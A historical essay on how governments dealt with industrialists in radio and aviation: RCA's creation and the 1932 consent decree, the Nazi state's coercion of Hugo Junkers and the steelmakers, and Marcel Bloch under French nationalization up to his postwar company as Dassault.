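A vacuum tube could amplify weak signals and generate continuous waves. Several companies held patents on parts of the technology, and during the war the government had protected manufacturers from infringement claims. Once that protection ended, nobody could legally make the best tubes without a rival's permission. In January 1920 the Navy urged GE and AT&T to settle the matter, and in July they agreed to cross-license their radio patents. AT&T also bought a stake in RCA.

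Westinghouse, GE's main competitor, first tried to build an international radio service through a subsidiary, International Radio Telegraph. The subsidiary's president went to Europe to sign up partners and found that Young had already secured most of the transatlantic traffic. Westinghouse then paid $335,000 for a group of radio patents, including some for important receiver designs by Edwin Armstrong. Those patents helped it get good terms when it joined RCA in June 1921.

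The resulting patent pool let the members use one another's inventions and divided the business among them. RCA operated the radio service and sold the equipment, which GE and Westinghouse manufactured. Howeth gives the main terms.

| Party | What it brought | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| GE | Alternator, patents and money | 2 million common and 135,174 preferred shares; 60 per cent of manufacturing after 1921 |
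| American Marconi's shareholders | Stations, patents and business | 2 million common shares and up to 2 million preferred |
| AT&T | Tube patents and $2.5 million | 500,000 common and 500,000 preferred shares |
| Westinghouse and its partners in International | Receiver patents and International's business | 1 million common and 1 million preferred shares; 40 per cent of manufacturing |

American Marconi's managers did well. Nally became RCA's president, and his colleague David Sarnoff took a senior post. For the rest of the staff, according to an unpublished history that Howeth quotes, the only change was "a different company name on the pay check." Nally now answered to Young, the chairman, instead of to British Marconi. He had little chance of keeping the old company going, so he probably lost nothing by cooperating early. Hooper had recommended keeping the staff, and GE needed people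 who knew how to run a radio service.

British Marconi lost its American subsidiary but received cash for its shares and kept a working relationship with the new company, RCA. Before the end of 1919, the two signed an agreement to exchange messages. In 1921 they became equal partners with a French and a German company in a South American radio venture, in which an American chairman held a veto.

Federal Telegraph had cooperated first, and in the early 1920s that looked like a good decision. In 1921 the company won a $13 million contract to build stations in China, but the Chinese government required it to own the patents on its equipment. At the State Department's request, the Navy returned, free of charge, the patents it had bought from the company three years earlier. According to Aitken, the Navy had no reason to keep them because American Marconi no longer existed.

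Federal lost most of its naval orders when the war ended, after a boom in which its workforce had grown to 300, according to Sturgeon, in *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*. It was short of money by 1922, and it put the China project into a joint company in which RCA held 70 per cent. The stations were never built. Clarence Mackay's group bought Federal in the mid-1920s and merged with the telephone company ITT in 1928, which made Federal a subsidiary of an ITT subsidiary ten years after it had sold its patents to the Navy.

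### The Navy's protests and the 1932 decree

RCA soon showed how little control the Navy had. It asked for a license to more than 140 government-owned patents, including German patents taken during the war. The Navy's policy was to license any American company that would license its own patents in return. RCA refused, and the matter went no further. The unsigned charter would have settled this by committing both sides to share their patents.

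The quarrel over vacuum tubes was more serious. The Navy had urged the patent holders to cooperate so that the public could buy tubes, but RCA refused to sell them to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that a few people at RCA were determined to create a monopoly. Young asked for patience, but Hooper replied in January that RCA's policy would lead the Navy to withdraw from its existing agreements with the company. In April 1921 the Navy formally criticized GE and AT&T.

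RCA responded by hinting that it would sue commercial users who put its tubes in other companies' equipment. A year later it agreed to sell tubes to competing ship services, but restricted how they used them. Howeth blames the former Marconi managers for bringing their old company's habits with them. That may partly explain it, but Young also wanted a monopoly. In December 1921 he told the Navy secretary, by then Edwin Denby, that competition between American stations in international service would benefit foreigners. Hooper had made much the same argument to GE in 1919, but by 1921 he was telling a member of the US delegation to the Washington disarmament conference that monopoly was "a very bad thing".

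Radio broadcasting, which nobody had planned for in 1919, brought RCA into conflict with many more people. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. RCA could not meet the demand, but it sued other manufacturers for infringement and would not license them on reasonable terms until 1927. The public resented this, and the House of Representatives told the Federal Trade Commission to study the industry. RCA also fell out with its partner AT&T, which sold its RCA shares in 1922. Their dispute over their patent agreement went to arbitration the following year.

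About five years after its founding, RCA was the leading American radio company, and GE and Westinghouse between them made everything it sold. In 1930 the three companies agreed to unify their radio businesses. The same year, the government sued RCA under the Sherman Antitrust Act, the main American law against monopolies. The case ended in 1932 with a consent decree (a court order whose terms the parties accept without a full trial) that separated RCA from GE and Westinghouse.

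Under the decree, GE lost the position it had gained by working with the Navy, though it had profited from that position for more than a decade. Both manufacturers later won government work on atomic energy. RCA remained independent until 1986. Sarnoff, its president at the time of the decree, had joined RCA when it took over American Marconi's business.

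## Hugo Junkers and the other German aircraft makers

American naval officers had to persuade General Electric to start a national radio company, but German officials who wanted Hugo Junkers's aircraft designs tried persuasion, then money and finally the police. Junkers, an engineer who had made his fortune from gas water heaters, began building the world's first all-metal aircraft in 1915 at his works in Dessau, near Berlin. The state took a majority stake in his aircraft company in 1925. He recovered the company the next year but lost it for good in 1933, partly to the same officials. *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (Byers, 2002) traces the quarrel through Junkers's diaries and company files, and draws heavily on the historian Lutz Budrass for the years after 1918.

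### The Moscow factory

During the First World War the army wanted Junkers to change his designs to suit its needs, and he resisted. By 1917 it had lost patience and forced him to merge his firm with Anthony Fokker's, one of Germany's largest aircraft producers, but the two men could not work together. Officers concluded that Junkers put his own interests above the state's. Many of these officers later joined the secret departments that planned Germany's rearmament.

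After the war the Allies banned aircraft production in Germany. Junkers's aircraft factory lost half its workforce between November 1920 and April 1921 and turned to making cutlery, ice skates and cookware. Junkers considered leaving the country but found the move too expensive. The army, now called the Reichswehr, wanted weapons factories in Soviet Russia, where the Versailles Treaty did not apply. Its first choice for aircraft was Albatros, which had been more compliant than Junkers during the war. But by 1921 Albatros was in trouble, and the Russians, who wanted the most advanced technology available, pressed for Junkers.

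Major Oskar von Niedermayer, who negotiated for the Reichswehr, spoke of a Soviet air force of up to 10,000 aircraft, at least 2,000 of them from Junkers. He also promised government money for materials and engines without consulting his superiors. On 21 November 1921, two of the army's three leaders came to Dessau. Junkers told them he lacked the capital to start or run a factory in Russia. They answered that the army would bear the risks. They meant the political risks, but Junkers assumed they meant the financial ones too. For secrecy, he had no lawyer in the room, and he kept no written record.

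The factory, at Fili outside Moscow, lost money. Junkers later claimed to have put about 10 million marks of his own into it. But he also made expensive mistakes elsewhere. Of the 47 F-13 airliners he built in 1923, only three reached the open market, because he gave most of his aircraft to partner airlines as his share of their capital. In 1925, already short of cash, he opened branch factories in Sweden and Turkey.

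On 1 October 1925 Junkers stopped paying wages. Six days later Ernst Brandenburg, the head of aviation at the Transport Ministry, offered 655,000 marks for 80 per cent of Junkers's airline and 60 per cent of the Russian business. Brandenburg had been planning this with the Reichswehr for months. In August he had written to an army captain about gaining "a decisive influence on the leadership of the firm". Junkers accepted to avoid bankruptcy. Later that month he had to let the aircraft company double its share capital to 7 million marks and place the new shares with a state trustee.

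The ministry merged the airline with a competitor, Deutscher Aero Lloyd, to form Deutsche Luft Hansa. Aero Lloyd's shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in the new airline, but the stake Junkers had surrendered went to the state.

### Recovery and insolvency

Brandenburg expected to make the aircraft company profitable within three months. But he had separated it from the airline, which had been its sales organization, and orders dried up. The workforce shrank to 650 by June 1926, and by August the company was losing more than a million marks a month.

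Meanwhile the Reichswehr had agreed to private arbitration over the Moscow factory, because it feared that Junkers would otherwise reveal its illegal work in Russia. In March 1926 the arbitrator, Walter Simons, who was president of Germany's highest court, ruled that the state had caused Junkers's financial collapse and should return his companies. The Reichswehr accused Simons, whose son-in-law had worked for Junkers, of bias, and the cabinet ignored the ruling.

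Junkers then turned to politicians and the press, whom he had courted for years with free flights, factory visits and donations. He sent more than a hundred copies of his account of the Russian affair to ministers and senior officials, and a second version to members of parliament. In December the *Manchester Guardian* published two articles on the Reichswehr's dealings with the Soviet Union, and the second closely resembled Junkers's account. His legal position was also strong, because the state could not liquidate the company without a three-quarters majority of the shares, and a buyer would have needed his permission to use his patents.

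The ministry gave up on 23 December 1926, returning the shares and writing off debts that it put at 26.45 million marks. Junkers paid one million marks in cash, handed over aircraft and equipment, gave up the last 20 per cent of his airline, and dropped all claims over Russia. By the following March he had raised another eight million marks, mainly by selling the Fili factory to the Soviet government.

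Junkers had gained a great deal from the dispute, but his resistance turned his main customers against him. The Transport Ministry decided to order as little as possible from him and bought thirteen aircraft in 1927, down from twenty-two the year before. The Reichswehr left him out of its rearmament plans altogether.

The Depression worsened the financial trouble that the boycott had begun, and in March 1932 Junkers suspended payment of his debts. Time's *Aeronautics* put the aircraft company's assets at $5.2 million and its liabilities at $3.1 million, so the trouble was a shortage of cash. Creditors of a bankrupt licensee were pursuing the engine company, and Junkers regularly put the profits of his other businesses into his research institute. He had recently dismissed most of his directors, presumably after a quarrel over this policy, according to Time.

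The Transport Ministry, a leading creditor, stopped its payments and subsidies. Byers thinks it was deliberately waiting until Junkers had to accept new management. In May the creditors followed the ministry's recommendation and leased the aircraft factory to a new company that Junkers did not run. In November he sold Junkers & Co., the heater business that had financed his research for more than three decades, to the engineering firm Bosch for 3 million marks. The sale let him keep his shares in the aircraft and engine companies, but he had to promise both companies the use of his patents.

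### Patents, shares and a treason charge

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, before Junkers had kept that promise. Junkers told Hermann Göring, the new head of aviation, that he was ready to serve the state, but kept delaying the transfer in the hope of better terms. Göring's deputy, Erhard Milch, had left Junkers's airline in 1925 to help run Luft Hansa, a move Junkers had regarded as treachery.

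On 10 March Milch demanded the patents and the dismissal of employees the government considered security risks. Junkers refused. On 23 March the Dessau police arrested three of his associates, including his son-in-law and Adolf Dethmann, a former communist who was managing the works. Milch also withheld orders. Junkers resigned his management posts on 7 April. Three weeks later Milch allowed the Dessau prosecutor, Erich Lämmler, to look into treason charges against other employees, including Junkers's son Klaus. On 2 June Junkers signed over the patent rights, and ten days later the Air Ministry confirmed that it would place large orders.

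By then Junkers had given the state what it asked for in March, but Milch now wanted the shares as well. At a meeting on 3 October the ministry's lawyers said that a treason charge based on the disclosures of 1926 and 1932 had no legal foundation. Milch went ahead because he thought the threat alone might be enough. On 17 October police arrested Junkers, who was 74, in Bavaria and took him to Dessau, where Lämmler and the president of the local chamber of commerce questioned him from eight in the evening until two in the morning. They told him to give up 51 per cent of the aircraft and engine companies that night or face prosecution in the morning. An expert would value the shares later, and the Air Ministry would settle any dispute. Junkers called the terms a diktat but agreed to them.

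Junkers still owned the rest of the shares, and potential buyers did not want him as a minority shareholder. In February 1934, around his seventy-fifth birthday, police confined him to his house in the Alps, cut his telephone line and barred him from contacting his lawyers or Klaus. He still got word to his lawyers in Berlin and transferred seventeen patents to his wife, Therese. That summer the supreme court refused to hear the treason case for lack of evidence, which threatened to invalidate the October agreement. The Air Ministry responded by having the law changed so that nobody could build aircraft without its permission and the state could take over private aircraft firms for "reasonable compensation".

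Junkers died of a heart attack on 3 February 1935, his seventy-sixth birthday. On 30 April Therese Junkers sold the family's remaining shares for 9 million marks and the patents for another 3.5 million.

By 1938, about five years after the state made Hugo Junkers sign over his majority stake, the state-owned company was by far the largest aircraft maker in Germany. Its workforce grew from more than 43,000 that year to 135,000 by 1944. The Soviet Union took over the Dessau works after the war, and by about 1953 neither Junkers's family nor the German state still had the company.

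### Why the state removed him

Junkers's reputation as an opponent of rearmament is partly deserved. In 1925 he wrote to Germany's president that people should stop believing that only military measures could protect them. He belonged to a liberal party, and local Nazis threatened him as an "old Democrat" in an anonymous letter. But he had also built military aircraft in Russia, Sweden and Turkey. According to Budrass, he at first viewed Hitler's government favorably, and he knew that it intended to build an air force. In 1933, while haggling over his patents and his control of research, he told the officials who were threatening him that his aims and the state's were the same.

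Financial weakness is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. The insolvency of 1932 gave the state its claim to the patents and left Junkers without money for a long fight. By the time Milch sought the shares, however, the aircraft factory was doing better, with a profit of about 171,000 marks in the year to September 1933 after a loss of 2.2 million the year before. If Milch had only wanted to rescue a failing supplier, he could have stopped in June, when he had the patents and new managers were running the factory.

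Junkers's position was hopeless because the state needed his works and did not trust him. In 1932 the Reichswehr estimated that Germany's aircraft factories could together build a hundred aircraft a month, and that its air force would last six weeks in combat. Milch planned to have several firms mass-produce the same designs, which required free use of patents and factories suited to assembly lines. But Junkers relied on skilled craftsmen and wanted to run a research enterprise. Many of Milch's officials had also been through the Russian affair and feared another one.

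In August 1934 Viktor Lutze, the leader of the Nazi party's stormtroopers, reported to Göring that Junkers's behavior had always caused friction, and that under the Weimar Republic his connections in all the leading parties had made it impossible to move against him. Lutze's account is hostile, but it matches what happened in 1926. Junkers used much the same tactics again in 1933 and 1934. He delayed, went to court and looked for influential friends, among them Lutze's predecessor, Ernst Röhm. He won in court, but there was no longer a free press or an independent parliament to make the government accept the result.

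Budrass found that the local party in Dessau began the investigations into Junkers because it wanted to control the works itself, and that Milch then used them for the ministry's purposes. The local party gained little, since Milch chose an outsider from the steel industry, Heinrich Koppenberg, to run the company. East German historians, by contrast, described Junkers's removal as a centrally coordinated act of the Nazi state.

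### Whether the family was paid

Popular accounts usually say only that the Nazis expropriated Junkers. The Deutsches Museum's *FA 043 Junkers-Werke Teilbestand Propaganda Juprop* (2023), a guide to his company's papers, dates the expropriation to 1933 and mentions no payment.

In the 1935 sale, the family received 12.5 million marks in compensation for the taking, more than four times what Bosch had paid for the heater business. This was a substantial sum for the patents and for shares in companies that had been insolvent three years earlier.

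It is harder to show that the payment was full. The 9 million marks bought only the shares that the family still had. If those were 49 per cent of both companies, the other 51 per cent would have been worth about 9.4 million at the same price, so whether the payment was full depends on what Junkers received for the majority. The terms of October 1933 left the value of that majority to be decided later and gave the Air Ministry the final say. Byers reports that on 1 December Lämmler received three million marks' worth of the aircraft company's shares from the ministry as a reward for his services. That would be an extraordinary reward for a local prosecutor, and the receipt may show only that he was holding the shares for the state.

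The price is also open to question. As the companies' most important customer, the ministry could influence what Junkers's shares were worth. It had held back orders while he owned the patents and released the orders once he gave in. Therese Junkers was negotiating under a law that would have let the state take the companies anyway. The sale is best described as an expropriation with considerable compensation, at a price the family was not free to refuse.

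### The makers who complied

On 20 October 1933, two days after Junkers gave way, Milch told the heads of Germany's aircraft and engine firms about his production program at a meeting in Berlin. He appealed to their loyalty and patriotism. They also had commercial reasons to agree, since the Air Ministry would soon be almost the only customer for aircraft in Germany and was offering them more work than they had ever had. Dornier, Heinkel, Messerschmitt, Arado and Focke-Wulf all grew rapidly on its orders, though their founders and owners fared very differently.

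Claude Dornier did best. He had bought his company from the Zeppelin group in 1932, and he still owned and ran it in 1945.

Willy Messerschmitt's company went bankrupt in 1931, but the success of his Bf 109 fighter made him so powerful that the company took his name in 1938. In 1942, after the costly failure of his Me 210 aircraft, the ministry pushed him out of general management. He remained a shareholder and continued to lead the design work.

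Ernst Heinkel supplied the state enthusiastically, and it paid for a large new bomber factory that his company ran at Oranienburg, near Berlin. In 1943 he had to turn his family firm into a joint-stock company and leave the management to others. He remained chairman of its supervisory board but had much less say over what the company built.

At Focke-Wulf, Henrich Focke lost his place in 1936, when the electrical group AEG took control of the company. Kurt Tank, the chief designer, became its leading figure. But the ministry supported Focke's work on helicopters, and he soon started another firm to develop them. The state took Arado from its owner, Heinrich Lübbe, in the same year. Lübbe had been willing to build military aircraft, but the usual account is that he refused to join the Nazi party.

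Four of these five men therefore lost all or much of their control over their companies, although none had fought the state as Junkers had. Compliance was still safer than resistance, since Messerschmitt and Heinkel kept their wealth and high positions and Focke got a second company. But it did not guarantee autonomy, because the ministry judged managers by their output and could replace them when an aircraft failed. Dornier's success is weak evidence that early cooperation helped, because Heinkel had cooperated just as early. Sole ownership does not explain it either, because Heinkel was also the sole owner of his company.

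### Freedom of contract and the Reichswerke

Historians disagree about how much freedom the Nazi state left to business, which makes it hard to say how typical the treatment of Junkers was. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, compares planning in the Soviet Union, which abolished private ownership of industry, with planning in Nazi Germany, which kept it. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that private property in Nazi Germany was more than a formality, because firms had ample scope to choose what to make and where to invest despite rationing and licensing. Even for war-related projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered firms a choice of contracts instead of using force.

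The historian Peter Hayes has called such claims half-truths. He argues that the Nazis' well-known improvisation and lack of a central plan should not distract from the spiral of intervention they set in motion. He has elsewhere compared business under the regime to a poker game in which the house deals, sets the ante and can change the wild cards whenever it likes.

The steel industry is a good test because its firms were far richer than the aircraft makers and did not depend on the state to exist. The steelmakers and the state quarrelled over iron ore. German ore was low-grade and expensive to smelt, so the Ruhr steelmakers preferred to import better ore from Sweden and Spain, but Hitler wanted a war economy that could do without imports. Stallbaumer (1999), in *Between Coercion and Cooperation*, traces what followed through Friedrich Flick's steel and coal group.

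In December 1936 Göring, who ran the Four Year Plan to prepare the economy for war, warned that mine owners who would not exploit their ore should sell to someone who would. The firms still held back. In July 1937 he announced a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, to mine and smelt the ore. Firms already mining in the Salzgitter district would have to hand over their fields in exchange for a minority of the new company's shares.

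Ernst Poensgen and Albert Vögler, of the steelmaker Vereinigte Stahlwerke, drafted a memorandum of protest and tried to get the rest of the industry to sign it. Göring followed their meetings through an informer, hidden microphones and telephone taps. In late August he let the industrialists know that he was beginning to regard their opposition as sabotage. Flick and several others refused to sign, and the protest collapsed.

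Flick had been hedging all summer. He attended Poensgen's meetings while his deputy, Otto Steinbrinck, negotiated with the Reichswerke over the transfer of his ore fields. On 13 August Göring thanked him in writing for standing apart from the other steel leaders. A week later Flick was still telling those leaders that he preferred a jointly owned private company to the Reichswerke.

This episode supports both sides of the historians' debate. The steelmakers had refused for two years to invest in unprofitable ore, and the state built its own works instead of forcing them. Göring did not take over their steel companies. That supports the claim that a firm could usually decline a contract. But once the state wanted the ore fields, the owners could not keep them, and they could not organize against the decision without risking a charge of sabotage. Stallbaumer explains this by a Nazi doctrine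 that property belonged to the nation and owners merely had the use of it under state supervision. How far Göring would have gone is unknown, because nobody held out long enough. A few cases of force may also have made many later contracts look voluntary, which limits what we can conclude from counting them.

Flick's caution seemed to pay off in January 1938, when Göring authorized him to negotiate for the lignite mines of the Petscheks, two branches of a Jewish family whom the regime wanted out of the German economy. Some historians see this as his reward, but Stallbaumer finds little evidence for that beyond the timing. She notes that Flick had lobbied officials for weeks and that Göring kept the right to distribute the property himself. Jewish owners had no freedom of contract. The representative of the Julius Petschek group sold in May 1938 for half his original asking price, as persecution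 worsened. The Ignaz Petschek group refused to sell, so officials investigated it for tax offences and used the findings as a pretext to seize its mines.

To get a share of the Ignaz Petschek mines, Flick had to offer the Reichswerke some of his hard coal mines in the Ruhr. He asked for terms that reflected what he thought his mines were worth, but the Reichswerke's head, Paul Pleiger, refused. As war approached, the state threatened to take Flick's mines without paying for them. In November 1939 Flick threatened to break off the talks and appealed to Göring, who sent word that he was busy. Flick eventually got his lignite, but he gave up a large part of his hard coal and later said he was disappointed with the deal.

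## Marcel Bloch and the nationalization of the French aircraft industry

In January 1937 the French government took over Marcel Bloch's aircraft factories and asked him to run the state company that absorbed them. He also kept a private design firm, which earned fees on the aircraft the state built. Three years earlier, Hugo Junkers had lost control of his works after police threats. Bloch, by contrast, gave up his factories under a law passed by an elected parliament, and he prospered under the arrangement until the German invasion.

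### Why the Popular Front wanted the factories

The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and the centrist Radical Party, won the election of May 1936 on a program that included nationalizing the war industries. Few people objected, according to *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman, 1990), partly because many still resented the profits arms makers had earned in the First World War. The state had also run its own arsenals since the seventeenth century, so even center-right politicians accepted nationalization as long as it was limited to arms.

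Pierre Cot, the new air minister, favored nationalization for a more practical reason. It would let him combine the aircraft firms directly. Germany was rearming, and France's aircraft came from many small firms that built in small batches and often overcharged. Air ministers had been trying to make these firms merge since 1928. A decree of October 1935 let Cot use contracts to force mergers, but he expected this to fail as earlier attempts had, and he had little money to offer as an incentive. Britain was bringing car makers into aircraft production, but French car makers were even harder to persuade than the aircraft builders.

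Strikes gave the government another reason to nationalize. In May 1936 aircraft workers occupied their factories, starting the largest strike wave of the Third Republic. Edouard Daladier, the defense minister, told parliament that the strikes had spread in private arms firms but not in state arsenals, a difference that strengthened his belief in nationalization.

The strikes also left the owners too weak and divided to resist. Their trade association met twice in July to discuss nationalization but could not agree on a position, so each owner negotiated for himself. Cot predicted that most would rather be nationalized "with a smile and a future" than without either.

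### What the state bought and what it left

Parliament passed the law in August 1936 by a large majority, but the Senate added a deadline of 31 March 1937 and a spending limit. Cot had wanted 400 million francs to buy out the aircraft makers and got 270 million.

Cot concentrated on airframes, meaning aircraft without their engines. He took over about 80 per cent of the airframe industry and grouped the factories into five regional companies, adding a sixth in Toulouse in 1937. The state was to own two-thirds of the shares and private investors the rest. Cot preferred this to running the factories as government arsenals because it cost less, involved less bureaucracy and gave the best builders a reason to stay. The air and finance ministries controlled the boards and could dismiss the managers.

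Most of the engine makers escaped nationalization because Cot could not afford them. The shares of Gnome et Rhône, the largest, were worth 231 million francs. He bought minority stakes in that company and its main competitor, Hispano-Suiza, and these gave the two ministries seats on both boards. He nationalized only one engine maker, Lorraine, which had about a tenth of the market.

Bloch and another aircraft builder, Henry Potez, had bought control of Lorraine with their companies and were its vice-presidents. According to the website entreprises-coloniales.fr, the state took Lorraine's works at Argenteuil but not the land or buildings, leaving a holding company that owned a lot of property and was owed compensation.

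The design offices were a harder problem, because the Air Ministry did not have the engineers to replace them. By November 1936 the ministry would let an owner either sell his design office along with his factories or keep it as a private business and develop prototypes at his own risk. If the ministry adopted a prototype, he could earn about 15 per cent of the market value of every aircraft built from it. Bloch and Potez negotiated a different arrangement, which became known as the Potez-Bloch Agreement.

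### The Potez-Bloch Agreement

The two men had been partners since the First World War, when they set up a company to make a propeller Bloch had designed. *1916-1945*, a history by Dassault Aviation, the company Bloch founded, reports that the government ordered 1,000 aircraft from the partners and their associates, then canceled the contract when the war ended, after about a hundred had been built. Bloch went into real estate and returned to aviation only after France created an Air Ministry in 1928.

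By 1936 Bloch and Potez were leading designers of military aircraft, and Potez was the industry's most successful manufacturer. Cot's chief negotiator began with Potez, hoping the other owners would follow.

Both sides had good reason to reach a deal. Cot could take the factories without the owners' consent, but he could not force designers to produce good aircraft. Bloch and Potez could have kept their design offices and lived on the 15 per cent, but they would have had no say over the factories that built their aircraft. Both men agreed quickly and urged the other owners to cooperate.

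Chapman puts the compensation for their factories, offices and landing fields at an estimated 27.3 million francs for Bloch and 65 million for Potez, together about a third of Cot's budget. Potez insisted on immediate payment and was the only builder to get his money before France devalued the franc in September 1936, so Bloch was paid in a weaker currency.

Bloch and Potez each got a salary of 300,000 francs a year to run a state company, Bloch at SNCASO in the southwest and Potez at SNCAN in the north. The companies could earn a profit of 10 per cent on top of production costs, and had to spend anything above that on equipment, moving production out of Paris, and social programs for employees. The state took on much of the risk of meeting payrolls and raising capital.

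The design facilities remained privately owned, but Bloch and Potez leased them to the state companies for as long as the two men ran those companies. The state had exclusive rights to the men's prototypes. In return, it paid them licence fees for designs from before nationalization and a fixed percentage on every aircraft built from their prototypes. It also paid them a percentage of the market value of aircraft that carried their names, whichever state factory made them. Cot later capped this second percentage payment at one million francs a year.

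Dassault Aviation's account gives Bloch's private design office less independence, saying that the air minister merged it with SNCASO in February 1937, a month after the state took his factories. The merger and the lease may be the same arrangement. If so, Bloch owned the office but SNCASO controlled its work, which made little practical difference while he was running SNCASO.

Some senators thought Cot had given away too much for too little control, and rumors spread that Bloch and Potez had agents inside the ministry. Aircraft workers at Orly complained that "genuine reactionaries", including both men, were running the new companies. Cot defended the agreement as a way to keep the two builders in the industry. The ministry had offered the same terms to others, who turned them down, probably because a small firm could earn more from the 15 per cent.

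Bloch lost some autonomy under the agreement. As a manager he could favor aircraft that earned him design fees, and at least once officials had to tell him that he could not decide alone what SNCASO built. In September 1938 Albert Caquot, an engineer who had organized aircraft production in the First World War, became president of all the state companies. He pressed Bloch to build fewer models, and by the following spring SNCASO was making only two.

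Bloch still did private business. He often gave subcontracts to firms in which he had an interest. In 1938 he began building his own factory at Saint-Cloud, near Paris, to make propellers and small engines.

### The owners who stayed private

Pierre Latécoère refused to let the state nationalize his company in Toulouse. Cot was prepared to leave it alone, but in April 1937 the workers occupied the factory to demand nationalization. After six weeks they agreed that the company could stay private if they could transfer to the new state company in the city, and 549 of his 807 employees left. Before the war, Latécoère, who was in poor health, sold factories in Toulouse and Anglet to another private builder, Louis Bréguet.

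Emile Dewoitine, also in Toulouse, campaigned alongside the union to have his bankrupt company nationalized, expecting state ownership to bring it money. The firm's weakness clearly led him to accept the state's terms. Nationalization worked out well for him, because he stayed on as a leading figure in the state company, which built his highly regarded Dewoitine 520 fighter.

Cot passed over several of the industry's pioneers when he chose directors for the state companies. One was Bréguet, who also lost his dockside factory at Le Havre. Bréguet recovered after January 1938, when Guy La Chambre replaced Cot as air minister. La Chambre was on better terms with private business, and private firms received most of the ministry's funding for expanding and modernizing the industry. Bréguet won orders for a new bomber, but the ministry would not return the Le Havre factory.

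Félix Amiot and Morane-Saulnier had also kept their design offices. State factories built Morane-Saulnier's 406 fighter in large numbers, but the firm's own factories were slow. When La Chambre threatened to cancel its contract, Raymond Saulnier answered, "That's your affair." In August 1939 La Chambre requisitioned Amiot's company because it was delivering too few aircraft, and put state engineers in charge.

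Gnome et Rhône, whose president was openly hostile to state intervention, raised its profit margin from 7 per cent in 1937 to 20 per cent in 1940. The state nationalized it only in 1945, for having worked for Germany.

By 1939, the ministry cared less about an owner's attitude to nationalization than about how fast he delivered. Bréguet, a pioneer whom Cot had pushed aside, was getting orders again, and Amiot had lost control of his company, which Cot had left alone.

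### Did nationalization delay rearmament?

The air force received 569 aircraft in 1936 and 418 in 1937, while the state was reorganizing the factories. By the end of 1937 Germany was building aircraft six times as fast as France. Georges Houard, editor of the aviation paper *Les Ailes*, had warned that nationalization would suffocate the industry, and he now accused Cot of evicting its pioneers. Conservatives blamed the unions and the new forty-hour week. The argument continued after France's defeat, when the Vichy government put several former leaders on trial at Riom.

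Nationalization disrupted production in 1937 because managers had to take inventories, rearrange factories and reassign staff. Deliveries fell by more than a quarter, but this was partly because 226 of the 418 aircraft delivered were bombers, which take more labor to build than fighters. One study that Chapman cites puts the fall in output at 11 per cent.

There is little evidence that the labor reforms did much harm. Joseph Roos, an Air Ministry engineer with little sympathy for the unions, found one factory that had made roughly the same kind of aircraft in 1935 and 1937. Its hourly output per worker had fallen by 5 per cent, which he did not consider serious. Cot pointed out that a private firm, Renault-Caudron, took 40 per cent longer than a state company to build the same Bloch bomber, at 20 per cent greater cost. But Cot was defending his own policy, and a comparison of one aircraft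 at two firms is weak evidence about how ownership affected efficiency.

Chapman concludes that the main obstacle was money, and budget figures support this. In 1937 the French air force received a sixth of France's defense budget, while the Royal Air Force received a third of Britain's. The French industry had only 116 million francs that year for new plants and equipment.

In March 1938, three days after Germany annexed Austria, the government's air council approved La Chambre's plan for more than 4,700 aircraft. By September 1939 the ministry had distributed 2.3 billion francs for plants and equipment. Monthly deliveries of warplanes rose from 41 in November 1938 to 176 in May 1939 and nearly 300 in August. Dassault Aviation puts the industry's annual production at 743 aircraft in 1937 and 3,163 in 1939, figures that evidently include more than air force deliveries.

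State ownership probably made the expansion easier, because Caquot could divide the work on a single aircraft among several companies, which rival owners would have been slow to accept. For the Morane 406, one state factory made the wings, another the fuselages and a third the tails, and a fourth assembled the aircraft near Nantes. Each factory could buy specialized tools and train workers for a narrower job.

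But it is hard to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of money. The state company in the southeast had production problems, as did the private firms Amiot and Morane-Saulnier. La Chambre later said that output had depended on a firm's director rather than its owner. Nationalization probably reduced production somewhat in 1937, when France had little money for aircraft anyway, and helped once the government was willing to pay for rearmament. Even then, the aircraft came late. Photographs taken in Toulouse three days after the armistice of June 1940 show Dewoitine fighters still on the production line.

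### Prison and deportation

Bloch left SNCASO on 15 February 1940 after a dispute with the Air Ministry. That October the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany, arrested him as a danger to national defense and public security.

Kurt Tank of Focke-Wulf led a commission that tested one of Bloch's bombers in July 1940, and the Germans wanted SNCASO to build 200 of them. They also wanted Bloch to work for them, but he refused, citing poor health. In August 1941, five years after the nationalization law, the occupation authorities appointed a manager for his companies in their zone, and Vichy's Commissariat for Jewish Questions appointed another for the rest of the country. This left Bloch, by then a prisoner, with no control over his property.

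His factories worked for Germany despite his refusal. The Germans requisitioned Saint-Cloud and put its production under the state-owned Junkers company. With Bloch's approval, his staff set up a new company to lease the factory to try to save it. Another of his businesses, at Talence near Bordeaux, also had to work for the occupiers.

In 1944 the Germans deported Bloch to the Buchenwald concentration camp, where he remained until its liberation on 11 April 1945. According to Dassault Aviation, the Germans offered to free him if he would direct a Focke-Wulf factory in Hanover, and nearly hanged him when he refused. The company has an interest in presenting its founder well, but his imprisonment and deportation are not in doubt.

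In 1941 the authorities gathered the state companies' design offices at Cannes, within SNCASO, where some of Bloch's engineers continued to work together on new aircraft. Several left after Germany occupied the south in November 1942. Henri Déplante, who had joined Bloch in 1930, escaped through Spain and fought with British parachute forces.

### From Bloch to Dassault

After the war Bloch took the name Dassault, which his brother had used in the Resistance. The state kept the companies it had created in 1936, but Dassault could start again at Saint-Cloud and Talence, which he had built or bought after nationalization, and at a workshop at Boulogne that his staff had acquired in 1942. Déplante came back and eventually became technical director of Dassault's company.

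Dassault's first jet fighter, the Ouragan, flew in 1949. The Mystère and Mirage fighters followed, and the Mirage sold widely abroad. Dassault's company concentrated on design, prototypes and final assembly and subcontracted much of the rest, some of it to state companies. This kept its workforce small and spared it the cost of large factories that would stand idle between orders. The division of work resembled the one in the Potez-Bloch Agreement, except that Dassault no longer managed the state factories.

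In 1957, about twenty years after nationalization, Dassault was France's leading fighter designer and owned his company outright. That year SNCASO, the state company that had absorbed his old factories, merged with its counterpart in the southeast to form Sud-Aviation, as *Sud-Aviation, la plus importante des sociétés françaises de construction aéronautique* recounts. A decade later Dassault took over Bréguet's company.

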